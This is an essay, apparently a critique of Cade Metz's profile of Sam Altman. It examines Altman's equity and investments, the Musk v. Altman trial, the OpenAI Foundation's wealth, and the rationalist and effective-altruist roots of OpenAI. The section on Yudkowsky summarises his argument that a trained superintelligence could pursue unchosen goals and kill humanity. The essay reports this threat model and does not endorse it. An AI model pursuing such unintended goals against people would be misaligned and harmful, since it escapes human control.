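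This trade was defensible for a charity that wants money soon. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, argued in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that it gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". But Metz's readers were offered protection against the extreme case, which is where the nonprofit gave up the most. The warrant may make matters worse. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that a reward for tenfold growth within 15 years will tempt the Foundation to favour speed when it should be cautious, and the Foundation's own committee decides whether a model is safe to release.

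### Altman's stake

On the walk in Napa, Altman told Metz that he held no stake in OpenAI. He would receive only a salary of about US$65,000, "whatever the minimum for health insurance is", and a "tiny slice" of an old investment by Y Combinator. Semafor had reported a week earlier that he took no equity when OpenAI added its for-profit arm, according to the Sherbrooke Record's *Sam Altman didn't take any equity in OpenAI, report says* (2023). Metz added the details about the salary and the Y Combinator investment.

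Altman left out the exception on 16 May 2023, when Senator John Kennedy asked him at a hearing how much he made. He said he earned enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. "I'm doing this because I love it," he added, as Fox News reported. In June he mentioned the Y Combinator interest again and called it "immaterial". *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (Robison, 2023) also gives a more practical reason for having no shares. Altman wanted to keep a majority of the nonprofit's board independent. He joked that he might take a single share so that people would stop asking.

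Molo brought up the Senate answer when he cross-examined Altman in May 2026, and Altman confirmed that he had an indirect interest through Y Combinator. His lawyers complained in a brief that Molo had produced "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew. Altman's answer to Kennedy was true of shares in his own name but false if "equity" includes exposure through a fund. He can't have been trying hard to hide the exception, because The New York Times had printed it less than seven weeks before the hearing, but he should still have told the senators.

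Altman later told the journalist Bari Weiss that he had also once held some OpenAI equity through a fund run by the venture firm Sequoia and had since sold it, according to *Sam Altman's OpenAI Equity Through Sequoia*, a repost on All Global News. He was also the legal owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, until OpenAI transferred control of it in 2024. OpenAI said that he had no financial interest in the fund. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, said that he had never told the board he owned it.

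His investments in other companies matter much more. A document that Molo showed the court listed his stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, worth a total of more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) lists the largest as $1.7 billion in Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. Some of the conflicts were small. Altman's stake in the chipmaker Cerebras was worth $3.2 million, while the company's deal with OpenAI was worth $10 billion.

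The serious case is Helion, in which Altman invested $375 million in 2021. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to look into working with Helion and vouched for the deal. So when he told Metz a few months later what he stood to make from OpenAI, he was already promoting a deal between the two companies. In 2024, Helion agreed to supply OpenAI with energy in the future. Altman said he had recused himself "on both sides" and did not sign the agreement.

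Even when an executive recuses himself, the people negotiating the contract still know what he owns. The House Oversight Committee (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Altman had also proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times its earlier worth. If his holding had risen in step, he would have gained about $9 billion on paper. That is close to the value of the 7% stake in OpenAI that the press said he might receive in 2024. *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that he told staff there were no plans for such a stake. It also reports that his lack of equity worried investors, who presumably wanted him to lose money if they did.

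Having no direct stake therefore doesn't show that Altman had no financial motive, but a man who cared mainly about money would surely have taken the shares. Brockman disclosed a stake of nearly $30 billion at the trial, which gives some idea of what Altman passed up. (Brockman also holds part of Altman's family fund, so Metz's most useful witness to Altman's character has money tied up with him.) Turning down shares also doesn't rule out motives other than money. In an interview with Vanity Fair in October 2026, Altman said that power "would be closer to true" as an explanation than money, though he preferred to talk about having an interesting and important job. He now regrets turning down equity, and called it a "big trust-destroying thing", according to Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*. The decision was meant to build trust, but I think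 he has a point, because an ordinary shareholding would have been easier to understand than the web of investments that came out in court.

Musk v. Altman did not settle any of this. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and an end to the for-profit structure. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that he had sued after a three-year time limit had passed. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims, and neither she nor the jury ruled on their merits. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The testimony is still useful evidence, but the verdict doesn't show whether Altman betrayed the charity.

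### Sharing out the wealth

Altman's "grand idea", as Metz calls it, is that OpenAI will capture much of the world's wealth through AGI and redistribute it to the people. Beside the lake at his ranch, he suggested US$100 billion, US$1 trillion and US$100 trillion. The largest figure is a thousand times the smallest, so these are hardly estimates. Among 8 billion people, they come to the following, next to what the OpenAI Foundation has actually held and given away:

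| Sum | One-off payment per person |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | $12.50 |
| $1 trillion | $125 |
| $100 trillion | $12,500 |
| Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 (about $167 billion) | about $21 |
| Foundation's grants in 2025 (about $41 million) | about half a cent |

Altman offered this idea as a remedy in case he was wrong and AGI did make human labour worthless. People who had lost their wages for good would need an income every year. Even the largest sum, roughly a year's world economic output at the time, would give each person about $500 a year if OpenAI invested it at 4% and paid out the returns. That would transform the lives of the very poor, but it would not cover a week's living costs in San Francisco.

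The Foundation's figures come from a tax filing that The New York Times obtained and reported on, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation holds $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, which make it the largest charity in the United States by assets. Its grants in 2025 came to about one four-thousandth of those holdings. The comparison is a little unfair, because the nonprofit started the year with about $14 million and received its new stake only in October. It has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to a Chinese summary of the same report, 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026). That is faster than in 2025, but still well under 1% of its holdings.

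The Foundation is also not redistributing money as Altman described to Metz. It has committed $25 billion, with no timetable, to health research and to protecting society against the risks of AI. This is probably a better use of the money than sending everyone $21, since a treatment for Alzheimer's would be worth far more. But it is philanthropy, so the Foundation chooses the causes instead of giving people the money to spend as they choose.

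A deeper objection is that OpenAI would have to capture the wealth before it could share it. Billions of people would then depend for their living on a company they couldn't vote out, whose directors could change the terms. Altman himself came to a similar view in October 2026, when he rejected the idea of one lab holding the technology and sharing out the gains. At the trial, he defended OpenAI's commercial turn by arguing that a charity could never have become so rich without it. Molo pointed out that Stanford had raised $3 billion from donors. "I do not believe I could get $200 billion into a nonprofit," Altman replied. He is almost certainly right, but that doesn't settle who should control the money.

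Awkwardly, the Foundation's wealth is also almost entirely OpenAI stock, so it may have less to give away if its safety committee halts an important model. Altman told Vanity Fair that the nonprofit would still govern OpenAI after the company sold shares to the public, and that the mission would take priority over returns if the two conflicted. Asked what would happen if the share price fell, he said, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know." That was the right answer, but it was easy to give because OpenAI had no public shareholders yet.

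## Rationalists and effective altruists in OpenAI's founding, and their replies to Metz

Metz gives part of the credit for OpenAI to people who feared AI long before most of the public had thought about it. In the NZ Herald text he makes three claims about them:

- Members of a movement "called rationalists or effective altruists" were "instrumental in the creation of OpenAI".
- Yudkowsky and what he wrote had "key roles" in the founding of OpenAI and of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014.
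- Altman credits effective altruists with alerting the industry to AI's dangers, but thinks they exaggerate them.

The claims about Yudkowsky are well supported, but the claim about effective altruists is weaker because most of what they did for OpenAI came after it was founded.

### Two groups that Metz treats as one

The rationalists came first. TIME (2023) reports that Yudkowsky founded his research institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 and the website LessWrong in 2009. In between, he wrote most of the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to reason, which attracted readers who talked about AI. In a conversation that the rationalist blogger Zack M. Davis recorded in October 2025, Metz described an old mailing-list message in which Yudkowsky said he lacked the people to build a friendly AI and would have to write a book on rational thinking to find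 them.

Effective altruism began as a movement for charitable giving. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009, asking members to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, and the movement took its present name in 2011. Many of its members still care most about global poverty or animals. But the movement had a link to AI risk from the start, because Ord also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom studied threats to human survival.

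Metz writes that this community began to worry about AI around the time Altman came to Silicon Valley, in the early 2000s. That date is about right for the rationalists but several years too early for effective altruism. He also describes both groups as convinced that AI is an existential risk, but many effective altruists are not.

Metz does have an excuse for treating rationalists and effective altruists as one group. Michael Vassar, who once ran Yudkowsky's institute, told him in the October conversation, "We created the EA community." Vassar reasoned that effective altruism only asks people to be rational about philanthropy. The two groups do share many members, even if his claim sounds like a boast, and it can be hard to tell who belongs. Metz complained that people all over the community deny being part of it. He gave the example of Dario Amodei, who he said was about the 43rd person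 to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and now says publicly that he isn't an effective altruist.

The distinction still matters for OpenAI's history because the rationalists supplied ideas and introductions before 2015, and the effective altruists supplied money and a board member afterwards.

### Ideas, introductions and money

In February 2015, three months before he emailed Musk about a Manhattan Project for AI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject.

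Eight years later, on 3 February 2023, Altman gave Yudkowsky even more credit, posting on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the message, which also said that Yudkowsky had got many of them interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was surely teasing a man who had spent two decades warning against dangerous AI. But Altman was one of the few people who made that decision, so he should know what influenced it, and the details are too specific to be only a joke.

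*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, confirms the part about DeepMind. It says that MIRI introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to their first major funder at a conference the institute organised. The funder was the investor Peter Thiel, whom Hassabis and Legg met in 2010. They might have found the money elsewhere, but few investors then took AGI seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they now regard the introduction, among other things, "with ambivalence or regret".

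The effective altruists' largest contribution came in 2017, when Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to the movement, gave OpenAI $30 million. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. The grant was large for a young nonprofit. By comparison, the investor David Sacks, an ally of Musk, put Musk's early contribution at more than $40 million. But OpenAI was already more than a year old when it received the grant, so the money can't have helped to create it.

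Staff with ties to one or both groups also mattered more to OpenAI's growth than to its founding. Paul Christiano, now on the Foundation's board, joined in 2017, and in 2021 he, Amodei and several other safety researchers left. Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* that Thiel warned Altman over dinner in November 2023 that Yudkowsky had programmed half of OpenAI's staff to believe in AI doom. Thiel was exaggerating. When the board dismissed Altman within days of the dinner, nearly all of the staff threatened to leave too.

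Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, gives a different account of the founding that leaves the rationalists out. In this account, the founders chose a nonprofit in response to Google's $600 million purchase of DeepMind, because they feared that Google's lead would become a monopoly. Altman's 2015 email to Musk supports this, since he wanted someone other than Google to get there first. The timing does too, since Yudkowsky had been publishing for well over a decade before OpenAI was founded.

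The two accounts are compatible, however, because Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's ideas made the founders care about AGI and Google's purchase of DeepMind made them hurry. The purchase frightened only people who already believed that AGI was possible and might decide humanity's future, and in 2015 they had mostly learned that from Bostrom and Yudkowsky or from their readers. DeepMind had also met its first major funder through Yudkowsky's institute.

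Ambition probably mattered too. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), the interviewer listed motives people attribute to OpenAI, such as safety and openness, and told Altman that he saw "an incredibly ambitious young man" in the history. Yudkowsky's writings could have appealed to such a man for a reason Yudkowsky never intended, because they described the most important thing anyone could build.

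### The selfie

Metz's evidence that Altman is close to this way of thinking is the selfie with Grimes and Yudkowsky, which he says Altman took at a party hosted by OpenAI and posted in March. The month is wrong, since TIME dates the post to February and Smoking Robot wrote about it that month.

The photograph is also poor evidence of closeness. On 5 December 2022, Yudkowsky had told Altman on Twitter that, as far as he could remember, they had never met. They had therefore known each other in person for less than three months, and possibly for only one evening. Yudkowsky had also recently said on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless that the heads of the major AI laboratories seemed "openly contemptuous" of the danger. Smoking Robot, which at first wondered whether the picture was real, interpreted it as Altman's response to Yudkowsky and a swipe at Musk. The photograph alone can't establish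 Altman's motive, but mischief is at least as likely as friendship.

Altman wanted to hear from these people, and that same month he sent a draft of *Planning for AGI and Beyond* to Soares, who left comments on it. Soares concluded that Altman had cut or reworded some passages so that they allowed for more points of view, sometimes including Soares's, but had not engaged with the arguments enough to change his mind on the important disagreements.

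In May 2023, two months after the profile, Altman signed a public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. This is consistent with what he told Metz about exaggeration, because he shares the fear but disagrees about how likely the disaster is. Metz doesn't report what odds Altman would give, or whose odds he finds too high. Yudkowsky told TIME's reporter that there was a 99% chance of AI wiping out humanity, and a person could think that figure exaggerated and still be very frightened.

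### Yudkowsky on OpenAI

Metz reports that Yudkowsky helped to inspire OpenAI, but not that he considers it a catastrophe. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that its launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that nothing else its founders had done mattered by comparison. On the podcast Bankless, he recalled a conference on AI disaster that Musk had attended. He had hoped that powerful people were finally going to act, but the result was OpenAI. He called it nearly "the worst possible way of doing anything" and said he had done his crying in 2015.

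He argues, roughly, that companies don't design the goals of a modern AI. They train it until it behaves well, and the drives it ends up with may match what its makers wanted only under the conditions of training. Evolution, for example, shaped humans to have children, but humans invented contraception. In his view, an AI much cleverer than people would then pursue goals that nobody chose, using resources that people need to live. People couldn't stop it, and they would die before they could learn from the mistake.

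If this is right, it hardly matters whether Google or OpenAI builds AGI first, since neither knows how to make it safe. Yudkowsky thinks OpenAI chose the wrong problem when it set out to stop a single company from owning AGI. He also rejects the assumption behind gradual release, that the harms will grow in stages and give warning. On Bankless he predicted that superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AI systems had killed a million people. In a March 2023 opinion piece for TIME he called for a total halt to the development of powerful AI, with international agreements that would allow governments to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

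Altman and Yudkowsky both believe that machines can surpass human intelligence and that this will matter more than almost anything else. They disagree about whether careful builders make a good outcome more likely. If engineers can learn to control strong systems by working with weaker ones, there is a reason to found a laboratory, and Metz reports that many of the worried researchers inside the labs believe they are the best people to build the technology. But anyone who thinks the first serious failure will leave no chance to try again has a reason to close every laboratory, including the careful ones.

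Yudkowsky was once closer to the people trying to build AGI than his later views suggest. A reader of *What just happened?*, a retrospective on LessWrong, recalls that MIRI once planned to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team. The plan called for years of theory first, which makes it much less reckless than a race between companies. But MIRI's admirers could reasonably have concluded that good people should build AGI before bad people did.

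Scott Alexander presents the rationalists' case against OpenAI, which is that it reduced the time available to solve alignment. In excerpts in *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, he writes that people working on alignment in the early 2010s wanted above all to avoid a race. He says they planned to leave DeepMind alone so that it could go slowly, and that OpenAI wrecked this plan. By early 2023, the forecast for superintelligence on the site Metaculus had moved from 2043 to 2031, which left researchers eight years to solve alignment instead of the twenty they had expected. Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted, and OpenAI can't be responsible for the whole change. The plan also depended on Google remaining patient for decades, which was a lot to expect.

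Other members of the two communities blame themselves. In 2021 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why nobody was panicking about OpenAI, and suggested that the movement stop funding it and stop advertising its non-safety jobs. *What just happened?* argues that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic turned "alignment research" towards making their systems more capable. Its author also admits to once voting down a critical post for fear that it would alienate OpenAI. Another reader argues more simply that telling people how important AGI is will always lead some of them to race towards it, either because they ignore the part about safety or because they decide that winning is the safest plan. If that is true, the warnings Altman praised for alerting the industry also encouraged some people to build AGI.

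### Replies to Metz

Neither rationalists nor effective altruists seem to have published a substantial reply to the 2023 profile, though individuals may have discussed it in passing. Their complaints about Metz mostly concern two of his other articles: "Silicon Valley's Safe Space" (February 2021), about Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, and "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion" (4 August 2025).

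Davis, who also criticises the rationalists, questioned Metz about both. He met Metz at a protest against AI development in February 2024 and published their first long exchange under his initials, ZMD, in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. Friends had told him not to talk to Metz.

Davis's main example from the 2021 article was a passage about Charles Murray, the co-author of *The Bell Curve*. Metz had written that Alexander "aligned himself with" Murray, who proposed a link between race and IQ. Davis said that in that post Alexander agreed with Murray about whether anti-poverty programmes work, not about race. Metz answered that what he wrote was true, and that Alexander and the community often discussed those subjects. Davis has the stronger argument. The sentence can be literally true and still lead most readers to believe that Alexander had endorsed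 Murray's views on race in that post. If Metz had evidence of Alexander's views on race, he should have cited it.

They also argued over the journalist Kelsey Piper. Metz had reported that she thought it could be unfair to discuss both critics and supporters, and wanted him to prove statistically which side was right. Piper told Davis that she had suggested checking one claim, that the blog led readers to right-wing extremism, against its annual reader survey. Metz replied that he had checked the passage with her before publication and that she had objected only afterwards. Even if she approved the passage, her suggestion as she describes it was sensible, and Metz made it sound silly.

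The angriest complaint was that Metz had printed Alexander's surname, which Alexander had kept off the blog because he practised as a psychiatrist. Metz said that he found it in less than five minutes, and that Alexander was too influential for a newspaper to leave out obvious facts about him. As proof, he pointed out that OpenAI had mentioned the blog in its response to Musk's lawsuit. He was right about the influence, since OpenAI's founders were debating one of Alexander's essays within weeks of starting the company. Davis's readers disagreed about printing the name. One compared Metz to a man who excuses a burglary by saying the lock was easy to pick, and another said any newspaper would look foolish for hiding a name anyone could find.

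The 2025 article raised an objection that applies more directly to the profile. Metz had described the rationalists' worries about AI as "near-religious" and, in an audio commentary, spoke of an argument based on faith. On 12 August Davis told him that the rationalists had written hundreds of thousands of words explaining their reasons. Davis said a reporter could call those reasons wrong, or quote experts who did, but that an uncertain argument is not a leap of faith. Metz replied that nobody knows how to get from today's systems to a machine that destroys humanity, and that his job was to make that gap plain to ordinary readers. Davis cited research showing that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. Metz said that trend lines sometimes stop, and that the laboratory behind that research had also found that AI slowed programmers down.

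Davis then asked about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Metz had been the first to report Hinton's departure from Google. Hinton puts the danger above 50% and didn't get the idea from a rationalist website. Metz answered that many of Hinton's students disagree with him. They do, but a dispute among scientists doesn't fit the religious comparison well.

They tried again in October, with Vassar and the former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. Metz said that a brick could fall on his head when he left the house, but bricks exist and the AI they feared might not. Davis replied that the particular brick might not exist either, and that people routinely assign probabilities to uncertain things such as the weather. He expected to be alive in 2027, though, and worried that panic over forecasts of imminent disaster would discredit the movement if today's language models turned out not to be the real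 danger.

Metz's best answer was that members of the community make the religious comparison themselves but get upset when an outsider makes it in a newspaper. Davis had written as a teenager that dreams of a technological utopia resembled stories of salvation, and in October he used the words "doomsday cult." He granted that the comparison fits the group's social life, but said that anyone can read its central texts and see whether the author appeals to evidence or revelation.

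The 2023 profile is gentler than either article and has nothing about faith, but Metz again never explains why Yudkowsky thinks AI will kill people. A paragraph on the argument would have been enough, and Metz could have made room for it by cutting the details about the cattle.

In October 2025 Metz was writing a book about the community. Davis said he hoped it would explain the ideas as well as the people, because the newspaper articles hadn't. Metz told him, "The book is different."
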